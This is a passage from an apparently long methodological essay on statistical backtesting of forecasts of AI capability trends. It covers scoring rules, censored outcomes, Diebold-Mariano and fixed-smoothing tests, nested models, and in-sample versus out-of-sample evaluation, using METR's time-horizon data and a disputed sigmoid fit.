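| Outcomes inside | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The wide interval does better on o3 by every score, but the narrow one does better on average over all three models because the other two errors were small. Three forecasts are too few to show which width is right. An interval with a true coverage of 80% would contain exactly two of three outcomes 38.4% of the time, and one with a true coverage of 50% would do so 37.5% of the time. Measuring coverage near 80% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 independent forecasts, or more if the forecasts overlap.

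Proper scores use more information than coverage because they depend on how far each outcome was from the forecast. When proper scores disagree, a tester has to decide how much extreme misses should matter. Nguyen and Fithian calculated 12 measures to score predictions of success on METR's tasks. Their baseline, a variant of METR's method that gives every model the same slope, beat METR's original on 11 of them.

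### Outcomes known only as a lower bound

For a very capable model, a tester may know only that the time horizon was "at least 16 hours", the longest that METR's task set could measure reliably up to May 2026. Statisticians call such an outcome censored.

If a model's outcome is known only to be at least 16 hours, scoring it as exactly 16 hours is wrong, because a forecast of 24 hours then gets an error of 0.58 doublings even though it may have been right. Leaving the model out is also wrong, because it removes the highest outcomes and so favours methods that forecast slow growth.

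A better way is to cap both the forecast and the outcome at 16 hours before calculating the error. Gneiting and Raftery show that a quantile score remains proper after any transformation that never reverses the order of values, which includes this cap. The CRPS has an equivalent version that adds up only the thresholds below 16 hours. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) instead puts weight only on high thresholds, to improve forecasts of strong winds. For the log score, the tester uses the total probability that the forecast gave to 16 hours or more instead of the density at a point.

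Suppose two forecasters each give a normal distribution in doublings, with a standard deviation of 1. Their medians are 8 hours and 24 hours. METR then reports at least 16 hours.

| Forecast | Probability of at least 16 hours | Error of the median | CRPS below 16 hours | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 8 hours | 16% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Median of 24 hours | 72% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

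The second forecaster did better, but a third with a median of 1,000 hours would have done better still, because an outcome known only to be above 16 hours can't show that a forecast was too high. The scores are still proper, since the third forecaster would score badly whenever the outcome was below 16 hours. But if most of the outcomes in a backtest are lower bounds, the test can show that a method forecast too little growth but almost never that it forecast too much.

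## Judging a difference from few, overlapping forecasts

In the worked series, the drift forecast was on average 0.06 doublings, or about 4%, closer to METR's estimates than the 212-day rule. With only three forecasts, the worse method can easily come out ahead by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues expect large datasets to reveal when a method has beaten the no-change forecast by luck, but people testing forecasts of AI trends rarely have a large dataset. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the test that economists usually use to tell skill from luck.

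### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test works on the loss differential, which is the difference between two methods' errors on the same forecast:

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ),

where e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ are the errors of the two methods on forecast t, and L is whatever loss the tester has chosen, such as the absolute error in doublings. A positive value means that the second method was closer. An outcome that surprises both methods equally cancels out.

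1. Calculate the loss differential for each of the n forecasts, and their average d̄.
2. Calculate the variance of the loss differentials, γ̂₀ = (1/n) Σ(dₜ − d̄)².
3. Calculate the autocovariances, which measure how far differentials j steps apart move together: γ̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σ(dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄).
4. Add them up to get the long-run variance, ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁), where h is the lead time counted in steps between origins.
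5. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄/√(ω̂²/n).
6. Compare the result with the standard normal distribution. If the two methods are equally accurate on average and n is large, DM falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

The test needs the long-run variance because neighbouring differentials often rise and fall together. Ten differentials that nearly repeat one another give little more information than one, and the ordinary variance γ̂₀ ignores this. When h is 1, the sum in step 4 has no autocovariances, so the two variances are the same.

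### How overlapping forecasts share shocks

Suppose a tester makes two-year forecasts from origins six months apart, so h is 4. Call the shocks in six successive half-years A to F. Each row of this diagram shows the shocks that affect one forecast.

| Forecast origin | First half 2023 | Second half 2023 | First half 2024 | Second half 2024 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
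| January 2023 | A | B | C | D | | |
| July 2023 | | B | C | D | E | |
| January 2024 | | | C | D | E | F |

Neighbouring forecasts share three of their four shocks, and a large shock C would push all three forecasts off in the same direction.

For a random walk whose drift the forecaster knows, each error is the sum of the shocks during the lead time. If the shocks have equal variance and the lead time is four steps, the errors of forecasts made one, two and three steps apart have correlations of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their long-run variance is therefore 1 + 2(3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 4 times the ordinary variance, so a long run of overlapping forecasts estimates the mean error about as precisely as a quarter as many independent forecasts would.

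Seven years of data, about what METR has, contain only three separate two-year forecast periods. If the method could forecast from the first day, monthly origins would give 61 two-year forecasts and weekly origins more than 260. The extra origins make the result depend less on which month the tester started in, but they add no new separate periods. If the method needs two years of data before its first forecast, only two separate periods remain.

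### The small-sample correction

The normal distribution in step 6 is a good approximation only when there are many forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two changes for small samples. A tester multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n],

and compares the result with Student's t distribution on n − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier corrects a bias in the variance estimate, which tends to be too small when n is small.

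The table shows the effect on a test at the 5% level. The last column shows how large the original statistic must be for the corrected one to be significant.

| Forecasts (n) | Lead time in steps (h) | Multiplier | Critical value | Original statistic needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 4.30 | 5.27 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.94 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.56 | 2.36 | 4.23 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.54 | 2.06 | 3.82 |
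| 61 | 24 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 3.25 |

The last row covers monthly two-year forecasts over seven years. When the lead time equals the number of forecasts, the multiplier is zero, so no result can be significant.

The correction leaves two problems with the variance. One is that the sum in step 4 can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and about 40% of the time with 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which automatically makes the difference significant in a two-sided test. In the simulations, that rule produced false positives almost half the time in the worst cases, instead of the intended 10%.

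The other problem is that Diebold and Mariano stop the sum at h − 1, because the errors of the best possible forecasts are not correlated beyond that. The errors of poor forecasts stay correlated for longer. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, compared professional forecasts of the current quarter's US unemployment rate with the no-change forecast. For 2007 to 2016, the original statistic was 2.83, which looks decisive. But the no-change errors had a correlation of 0.70 from one quarter to the next, which the formula ignored because h was 1. When Coroneo and Iacone included the longer correlations, the statistic fell to 1.81. The errors of a no-change forecast of a growing AI series also stay correlated for longer, because the forecast is too low nearly every time.

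### Fixed-smoothing tests

The usual theory assumes the tester knows the long-run variance exactly, which is harmless with a thousand forecasts but badly wrong with twenty. Fixed-smoothing tests use a smoothed variance estimate that can't be negative, and they raise the critical value to allow for noise in that estimate. Coroneo and Iacone study two versions of these tests.

The fixed-b version gives distant autocovariances less weight. It multiplies γ̂ⱼ by 1 − j/M and drops every lag from M onwards. The critical value depends on b = M/n, the share of the sample that the lags span. For a two-sided 5% test it is approximately

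1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³.

With 40 forecasts and M = 6, b is 6/40 = 0.15 and the critical value is 2.41. A larger M accounts for longer correlations, which reduces false positives, but it also raises the critical value, which makes real differences easier to miss.

The fixed-m version splits the series of differentials into waves of different frequencies and estimates the long-run variance from the m slowest ones, which capture differentials that stay high or low for a long time. The statistic then follows Student's t distribution on 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of n, rounded down. For 40 forecasts, m is 3 and the two-sided 5% critical value on 6 degrees of freedom is 2.45. The degrees of freedom grow slowly with n, which is reasonable because a short run of correlated forecasts contains little information about its long-run variance.

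*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) includes a cruder alternative in its software package. The tester cuts the forecasts into a few consecutive blocks, averages the differentials in each, and runs an ordinary t test on the averages. With seven years of data and a two-year lead time, three blocks would be a natural choice. Forecasts near the edges of neighbouring blocks still share a few shocks.

The choice of test can decide whether a difference in accuracy is significant. Shin and Schor compared 40 quarterly forecasts of US output growth with the no-change forecast. The difference was significant at the 5% level under the original test, the 1997 correction and a third standard variant, but not under the fixed-b test, the fixed-m test, a relative of the fixed-m test or the block test. They recommend trusting the second group, the fixed-smoothing tests, when the two groups disagree.

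### How often the tests go wrong

Shin and Schor simulated pairs of equally accurate methods, so every significant difference was a false positive. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. With 25 forecasts and a lead time of 12 steps, which would correspond to one-year forecasts from 25 monthly origins, the original test gave one about 35% of the time, the corrected test about 13%, and the fixed-b test about 8%. With 75 forecasts, the figures were 16%, 11% and 5%.

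A test can also miss a real difference, and small samples make this very likely. Shin and Schor made one method truly better and held false positives at 5%. With 75 forecasts, the fixed-b test found the difference 13% of the time at a lead time of one step and 7% of the time at 12 steps, which is barely above the false positive rate. With 1,000 forecasts, the rates were 81% and 63%.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse's simulations show roughly how large a difference must be to be detectable with few forecasts. The table shows results for one-step-ahead forecasts at the 10% level, using the 1997 correction.

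| Forecasts | Ratio of the two methods' error variances | Ratio of typical errors | Chance of finding the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 16 | 7 | 2.6 | 82% |
| 32 | 3 | 1.7 | 68% |
| 64 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |

With eight forecasts, one method's typical error has to be three and a half times the other's for a test to have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. These simulations assumed that the two methods' errors were independent. Two trend lines through the same AI data usually miss in the same direction, which makes the differentials less noisy and a given gap easier to detect, but the gap is also likely to be small. In the worked series, the average errors of the 212-day rule and the drift forecast differ by a factor of only 1.2.

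For one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend the 1997 correction because it keeps false positives near the intended rate and finds real differences more often than the fixed-m test. For longer lead times, they recommend the fixed-m test.

### Testing the worked series

The three forecasts in the worked series cover separate periods, so h is 1. The loss differentials, calculated as the 212-day rule's loss minus the drift forecast's, are 0.053 doublings for o3, 0.223 for GPT-5 and −0.091 for Claude Opus 4.5. The drift forecast was therefore closer for o3 and GPT-5 but further off for Claude Opus 4.5.

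The average is 0.062 and the variance is 0.0164, so the original statistic is 0.062/√(0.0164/3) = 0.83. The multiplier for three forecasts is √(2/3), which reduces the statistic to 0.68. The 5% critical value on 2 degrees of freedom is 4.30. If the two methods were equally accurate, a statistic at least this large would occur about 57% of the time. The fixed-m test gives the same answer because m is 1 with three forecasts, which makes its variance estimate the same as the ordinary one.

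This result does not mean that the methods are equally good, because the data are compatible with a large advantage for either one. The 95% interval for the drift forecast's average advantage runs from −0.33 to 0.45 doublings, while the 212-day rule's average error was only 0.38. Even a forecaster who had predicted all three time horizons perfectly would have got a statistic of 1.81 against the 212-day rule, far below the 4.30 needed for significance.

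The loss differentials also contain less information than the errors do. When both forecasts are too low, the difference between their absolute errors equals the gap between the forecasts, however large the errors are. For o3 the forecasts were 71 and 74 minutes, so neither method could have beaten the other by more than 0.053 doublings. For Claude Opus 4.5 the forecasts were 306 and 357 minutes, and METR's 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so measurement error alone could have determined which method did better.

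The drift forecast does better against the no-change forecast, which it beat for all three models. The corrected statistic is 3.56 with absolute errors, below the 4.30 needed for significance, but 4.78 with squared errors. The evidence is weak because the result depends on the error measure. Setting the origins by release date also biases this comparison against the no-change forecast.

Diebold and Mariano's paper also covers exact tests for small samples. The simplest counts how often each method wins. If the forecasts are independent and the two methods are equally likely to win each one, one of them will win three out of three a quarter of the time. The test needs at least six forecasts to reach the 5% level, and with six, one method must win them all.

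### When one model contains the other

The 212-day rule is a special case of the drift forecast, since both start from the last value and the rule fixes the slope that the drift forecast estimates. Statisticians call such models nested, and trend forecasts often are. For example, a curve that allows for acceleration in logarithms becomes a straight line when the acceleration is zero.

The Diebold-Mariano statistic does not follow a normal distribution when one model nests the other and the smaller model is true. As data accumulate, the larger model estimates its extra parameter more precisely, and its forecasts converge on those of the smaller model. The loss differentials and their variance both shrink towards zero, so the statistic becomes the ratio of two shrinking quantities. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the distributions that apply instead, which depend on how the forecaster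 fitted the models.

Clark and Kenneth West took a simpler route. If the smaller model is true, the larger one should have the bigger squared error, because it adds the noise of estimating a parameter that isn't needed. They therefore add the squared gap between the two forecasts back to the loss differential:

e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts of the smaller and larger models. Since f₂ − f₁ = e₁ − e₂, this equals 2(f₂ − f₁)e₁. It is positive whenever the larger model moved the forecast in the right direction, even if it moved it much too far.

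In the worked series, the drift forecast was above the 212-day rule every time, and the rule was too low every time, so all three adjusted differentials are positive. Their statistic is 2.78, compared with 0.68 before the adjustment. This exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% value of the normal distribution that Clark and West suggest using, but not 2.92, the corresponding value of Student's distribution for three forecasts. The adjusted test is evidence on whether time horizons really grew faster than one doubling every 212 days. Even if they did, the drift forecast could predict no better than the rule because its slope is badly estimated.

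Clark says on Estima's *DMARIANO*, a forum page for users of a statistics package, that the ordinary test is conservative at short lead times. If the test still favours the larger model, he takes that as a good sign that the larger model is more accurate on samples of that size.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White instead changed the hypothesis being tested. They compare whole forecasting methods, including the model, how it is fitted and the length of the estimation window. Coroneo and Iacone explain that the Diebold-Mariano test remains valid for this comparison even when models are nested, because estimation error does not vanish when the window's length is limited.

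The difference between the two hypotheses matters for short series. In comparing a no-change forecast with a drift forecast, Clark and West test whether the true drift μ is zero, while Giacomini and White test whether the two forecasts are equally accurate. On a random walk, the forecasts are equally accurate at the break-even point given earlier, |μ|/K = 1/√m. Giacomini and White's test is the one needed to choose a method for forecasting AI progress, but it strictly applies to fixed-length windows, and the drift since GPT-4 is estimated on an expanding window.

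All of these tests assess the average difference between two methods. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the ordinary test loses power if one method's advantage changes over time, because the change adds to the test's estimate of the noise. This could easily happen with METR's data, where a trend fitted to a long period might forecast better before 2024 and one fitted to a short period might do better afterwards.

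### Pooling series that share models

The obvious way to get more evidence is to run the same backtest on many series and combine the results. If N series have equally noisy loss differentials with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average is as informative as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent series. Twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of such benchmarks can be worth more than two. With a correlation of 0.2, twelve are worth 3.8, and the limit is five.

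The same few models set the records on many AI benchmarks, so a forecaster can't assume that the correlation between benchmarks is low. The technology costs that Farmer and Lafond pooled had much less in common. Training compute is a partial exception because it measures what developers put into a model, but a jump in compute also tends to raise benchmark scores.

A tester can allow for this by averaging the loss differentials across series at each origin, then testing the averages. Twelve benchmarks and three origins give 36 differentials, and treating them as independent gives a critical value of about 2.03. Averaging by origin leaves three numbers and a critical value of 4.30. Pooling then helps only by making the averages less noisy, since errors specific to one benchmark partly cancel. If the lead times overlap, the averages still need the corrections for overlap.

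Pooling also changes the hypothesis being tested. A method that does best on average over twelve benchmarks may do badly on time horizons, and the average depends on which benchmarks the tester included.

### Shorter lead times, full error tables and Bayesian comparison

A seven-year series contains three separate two-year periods, seven one-year periods and fourteen half-year periods, so shorter lead times give more independent forecasts. But a method that beats another at six months may lose to it at two years, because the starting value matters most at short lead times and the slope at long ones. Measurement error is also larger relative to the growth being forecast at short lead times. METR's factor-of-two error is about as much as its time horizons grow in seven months on the original trend. A tester who needs to know how well a method forecasts two years ahead can't rely on six-month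 tests alone, although a method that fails at six months probably shouldn't be trusted at two years.

With three or four separate periods, the tester can also skip the significance test and publish every error by origin and lead time, along with the number of periods that don't overlap. Readers can then see whether a method's lead comes from a single release. In the worked series, for example, one model accounts for most of the drift forecast's advantage. But this approach has no agreed threshold, so readers may find patterns in noise.

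A Bayesian comparison gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If the tester starts with no opinion about the drift forecast's average advantage or the size of the scatter, the three differentials give a probability of about 72% that the drift forecast is better than the 212-day rule. This is more useful than "not significant" to someone who has to pick one of them today, but 72% is too close to even odds to justify much confidence in the choice.

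The probability that one method is better depends on the tester's starting opinion. A tester who expects two such similar methods to differ by only about 0.1 doublings either way, and who treats the scatter as known, would get a probability of 69% and an expected advantage of 0.03 doublings, half the measured one. With so few data, a tester should show results for several starting opinions, which evidence from other technologies could reasonably shape. Bayesian methods must also account correctly for overlap. Treating 61 monthly two-year forecasts as independent would produce a very confident probability from only three periods of evidence.

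## Does an out-of-sample test reveal more than in-sample fit?

Hiding part of a short series leaves little data for the fit. By late 2025 METR had labelled only 15 models as state of the art, so a tester who hides the last five has ten left to fit. Econometricians have long argued about whether out-of-sample tests justify this loss of data. In 1980, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee insisted that tests of predictive ability should rely mainly on out-of-sample performance, and many researchers came to discount any result that failed such a test. Others think the practice wastes data and gives little protection.

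### Why hide data at all?

Adding parameters to a curve never worsens its least-squares fit to old data, even if the parameters are useless. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, calculated the size of this effect for a regression with k predictors that have no real influence. Least squares fits chance correlations, so the in-sample sum of squared errors is lower than the true model's by an average of k times the noise variance. Those correlations do not recur in new data, where the same coefficients make the sum higher than the true model's by the same average amount.

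The effect is larger when a researcher tries many models. Hansen and Timmermann set a threshold that a single useless model with four predictors would pass in-sample 5% of the time. If the researcher can choose the four predictors from 25 candidates, the chance that at least one model passes in-sample is more than 70%. Out of sample, the researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from 20 candidates to have even a 5% chance that one passes.

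A second argument for out-of-sample tests is that trends change. A straight line closely fits the logarithms of METR's time horizons since 2019, although their growth seems to have sped up in 2024. Most of the variation in such a series comes from growth, so any rising line accounts for most of it. A rolling-origin test gives separate errors for each period, and Hansen and Timmermann value it for showing when a method worked and when it failed.

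Finally, a backtest imitates what a forecaster does. Farmer and Lafond argue in *How predictable is technological progress* that this matters most when the model is wrong in some way, as they expect any model of something as complicated as technological progress to be. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed their framework for the same situation.

### Intervals that are too narrow

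The best evidence that in-sample errors mislead forecasters comes from prediction intervals. Forecasters often build these intervals by measuring the residuals, the gaps between the fitted curve and the data, and assuming that future errors will be about as large.

Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, measured how often values fell outside the intervals for the 1,001 series of the first M competition. In the data used for fitting, the share was close to what theory predicts. In the forecast period, it was much higher for the great majority of series, lead times and methods. Lusk and Belhadjali, two of those colleagues, had found in 1986 that 95% intervals from one standard family of models contained only about 80% of later values in 111 of the series.

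Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, compared fitting errors with forecast errors and found the discrepancies "quite large and somewhat variable". Because the discrepancies vary, a forecaster can't correct every interval with the same multiplier. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, also attributes overly narrow prediction intervals to forecasts being less accurate than the in-sample fit suggests.

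In the worked series, the trend regression's in-sample residuals were also smaller than its forecast errors. Its average absolute residual was zero at the first origin, where the line passed through both points, and about 0.24 and 0.25 doublings at the next two. The average over the three origins was 0.16 doublings, while the forecasts missed by an average of 0.43.

### The case for using all the data

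Inoue and Kilian argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (working paper 2002, journal version 2005) that when a result holds in-sample but fails out of sample, the out-of-sample test often had too little data to detect a real effect. Researchers tend to conclude instead that the in-sample result was spurious.

Holding out data makes the estimated slope of a trend line less precise. With 15 evenly spaced values and independent errors with equal variance, fitting only the first ten makes the slope's standard error 1.84 times as large. Inoue and Kilian simulated a more general case, placing the first forecast origin between 30% and 70% of the way through the sample. Without a search over models, the in-sample tests detected a real relationship more often than the out-of-sample tests at every setting.

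Inoue and Kilian also argue that hiding data does not stop data mining, which here means trying many models and reporting the best. Once researchers have run a rolling-origin test, they know how each model did on the hidden data and can try another before publishing. The same thing can happen unintentionally if several researchers each try one model and journals publish only the successes. Inoue and Kilian recommend raising the critical values of both in-sample and out-of-sample tests to account for the models tried. After that correction, the in-sample test for an effect in a predicted direction was still the most powerful, but the in-sample test for an effect in either direction was sometimes less powerful than rolling-origin tests.

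On breaks in trend, Inoue and Kilian cite work by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken on a predictor that matters in only part of the sample. With enough data, the usual full-sample test is certain to detect the predictor's effect, but an out-of-sample test may miss it. The full-sample test fails if the effect reverses exactly halfway through and the two halves cancel, but Inoue and Kilian regard this case as a curiosity.

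This argument is of limited help with AI trends, because Inoue and Kilian ask whether a relationship exists, and nobody doubts that time horizons have grown. An analyst needs to know which growth rate to extend, and detecting growth somewhere in the sample doesn't show which one. Inoue and Kilian treat choosing the better forecasting model as a separate question.

Francis Diebold, who co-designed the test that economists usually apply to backtests, explains in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that he and Mariano intended it for comparing forecasts, which may come from surveys or from people with no explicit model. He objects that researchers mostly use it to compare models, for which he considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling. Hansen and Timmermann's *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* gives this view some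 mathematical support by showing that out-of-sample statistics for regression models are equivalent to conventional Wald statistics, which test whether coefficients are zero. Diebold welcomed the result as confirmation that most such backtests discard data for no good reason.

### Information criteria and leave-one-out scores

Information criteria allow for overfitting without hiding any data. They add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of in-sample error. Two common ones, for a model with n observations, k parameters and a sum of squared residuals RSS, are

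AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are both used to select the model with the lowest value. The AIC's penalty comes from the calculation above, in which useless predictors lower the in-sample error by k on average and raise the error on fresh data by k. The BIC's penalty is heavier than the AIC's when there are at least eight observations.

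But "fresh data" in that calculation means new observations with the same values of the predictors. For a trend line, the predictor is the date, so the AIC estimates how well a curve would match new measurements at the old dates, which is much easier than extrapolating. The table shows the squared error from badly estimated coefficients, as a multiple of the noise variance, for curves fitted to 15 evenly spaced values.

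| Curve | Average over the dates in the data | Five steps after the last date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic | 0.20 | 4.39 |

At the old dates, the quadratic adds only slightly more expected error than the line. Five steps ahead, it adds more than seven times as much, yet its AIC penalty is only two points higher. Someone who believed the model could calculate the right-hand column from the full sample, so this is a weakness of the AIC, not of full-sample methods in general. That calculation still assumes that the curve has the right shape.

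In leave-one-out scoring, the tester removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, and computes the model's log score for the missing observation. The tester repeats this for every observation and adds up the scores. This protects against overfitting, but like any random split of a trend, it mostly tests interpolation between observations rather than extrapolation beyond them.

### What held-out data protects against

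*Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?* (Clark, 2000 working paper, published in 2004) tested the claim that backtests guard against data mining. In one set of simulations, Clark generated 120 observations and ten candidate predictors with no real influence. A standard search procedure dropped the insignificant predictors one by one, but kept at least one predictor in nearly 70% of the simulations. Clark then checked the surviving models on the last 20 observations with four out-of-sample tests.

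When the search used only the first 100 observations, the tests wrongly confirmed 4.6% to 20.2% of these overfitted models, depending on the test. When the search used all 120, they wrongly confirmed 22.4% to 50.6%. In the second case, Clark still estimated the coefficients on earlier data before making each forecast, but he had chosen the predictors using the later data as well. He notes that many researchers work this way.

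Clark's result supports both sides. Held-out data protects against overfitting if it plays no part in choosing the model, but much less if it does, which is Inoue and Kilian's point about repeated attempts. An information criterion can't fully replace held-out data, since Clark also reports that even the BIC has a considerable chance of overfitting in small samples.

Hansen and Timmermann argue that out-of-sample tests are hard to pass by luck because estimation error puts larger models at a disadvantage. Tests that compensate larger models for this error, such as Clark and West's, lose much of that protection. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, because good forecasts from a model that fits poorly in-sample are more likely to be luck.

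The case for backtests is strongest when the models are large relative to the amount of data. *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) analyses regressions in which the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of observations. The out-of-sample test can evaluate hypotheses about the future accuracy of such models, which standard full-sample tests can't do.

The better test for an AI trend therefore depends on the question. A test on the full series is better for finding out whether growth sped up in 2024, provided that it allows for every break date the analyst considered. A backtest is a more direct way to find out which method would have forecast best with so few data, because all the candidate curves are simplifications and their estimation error is part of what the analyst wants to measure. However, an analyst who saw METR's chart before choosing a curve is closer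 to Clark's second case than his first.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

A 2026 dispute over METR's data shows what can go wrong with in-sample comparison. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

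h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. The mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and its growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid's inflection point would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues argued from their earlier date that a plateau soon was at least plausible.

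The errors are in raw minutes, so the newest models determine the result. On METR's earlier task set, a curve that predicts 10 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 5.4 adds only 21 to the sum of squared errors, while one that misses GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% adds 190. The sigmoid was fitted to minimise this sum, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the minutes, so the comparison favoured the sigmoid from the start.

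The AIC would not have corrected this. Computed mechanically from the two mean squared errors, it favors the sigmoid by about 36 points, even after the two-point penalty for the extra parameter. The penalty adjusts for the number of parameters but not for fitting a curve with one error measure and scoring it with another.

Ge and colleagues point out most of these problems. They say that their evaluation is in-sample because the dataset is small, that the different loss functions make the comparison unfair, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast.

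Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies the base model's ability by the gain from training it to reason step by step. Its mean squared error was 203.69 with sigmoid components and 2,874.67 with exponential components, the latter more than eight times that of METR's exponential. The version with exponential components can reproduce METR's exponential almost exactly when the reasoning gain is close to zero. It scored worse because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on time horizons.

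### The ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but it can be estimated from their results. A sigmoid with its inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes through METR's values for GPT-5 (138 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) has a ceiling of about 230 minutes, or just under four hours. The reported error also sets an upper limit. With a mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models, the curve can't miss any one of them by more than about 20 minutes. It was therefore at most 158 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower at the inflection point two months earlier. The ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point, so it is below about 5.3 hours.

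Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit. METR's first estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the revised estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes was public before Ge and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2026. Both estimates are above the reconstructed ceiling, but the first estimate's 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so Opus 4.5 alone could not refute the curve.

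Later models far exceeded the reconstructed ceiling of about four hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about three times the ceiling, and even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

The original exponential failed along with the sigmoid. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every 207 days gives slightly under four hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The reconstructed sigmoid gives a little over three hours. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of more than three, so this release is evidence against slow growth in general but does little to show which of the two shapes is better.

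It also says little about whether progress will level off later. Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential:

h ≈ γ·e^(δ₂)·e^(δ₁d).

Doubling the ceiling γ and subtracting ln 2 from δ₂ leaves every value unchanged, so data from this part of the curve can't determine the ceiling. A sigmoid with a ceiling of several thousand hours could fit all of METR's measurements so far and still flatten in a few years. The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 ruled out one ceiling and is a reason to distrust inflection dates estimated from 15 points in raw minutes.

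Ge and colleagues' broader argument could also still be right. They think that growth has continued because reasoning training took over when gains from larger base models slowed, and that it will stop unless developers find new breakthroughs. Their two-component model dated the slowdown in reasoning gains to June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The failure of the single sigmoid doesn't show whether another breakthrough will follow.

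### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 online analysis, compares growth curves while avoiding the problem of raw minutes. It estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of each AI model together, on a scale where steady exponential growth is a straight line. It tries four curves for ability over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that saturates.

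The four leave-one-out scores differ by at most about six points, which is too little to choose between the curves according to the analysis, but the forecasts are far apart. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
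| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the time people need for each task as exactly known.

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the analysis left out models from before 2024, and expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Refitting on all the data brought the four scores even closer, to within about three points. But the early models put a kink in the series that no single smooth curve follows well, so the scores are similar partly because all four curves fit the kink poorly.

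Leave-one-out scoring could hardly have separated these four curves. Each observation is an AI model's result on a task, so when one is left out, that AI model's other results still indicate its ability. A curve therefore scores well if it describes abilities over the observed years, and all four do.

New data can distinguish the quadratic from the straight line, but not immediately. The quadratic reaches a time horizon of one month in November 2027, ten months before the straight line does. At the straight line's doubling time of 4.3 months, that delay is 2.3 doublings, so the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about five. That gap would be visible even if a measurement were wrong by a factor of two, but METR would need tasks long enough to measure it.

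## Choices made with hindsight

The person who designs a backtest can see the later data, even though the line is fitted without it. Anyone who backtests an AI trend today knows that METR's time horizons kept growing and that progress sped up around 2024. The tester can use that knowledge, deliberately or not, when choosing the series, the models, the start date, the curve and the variable.

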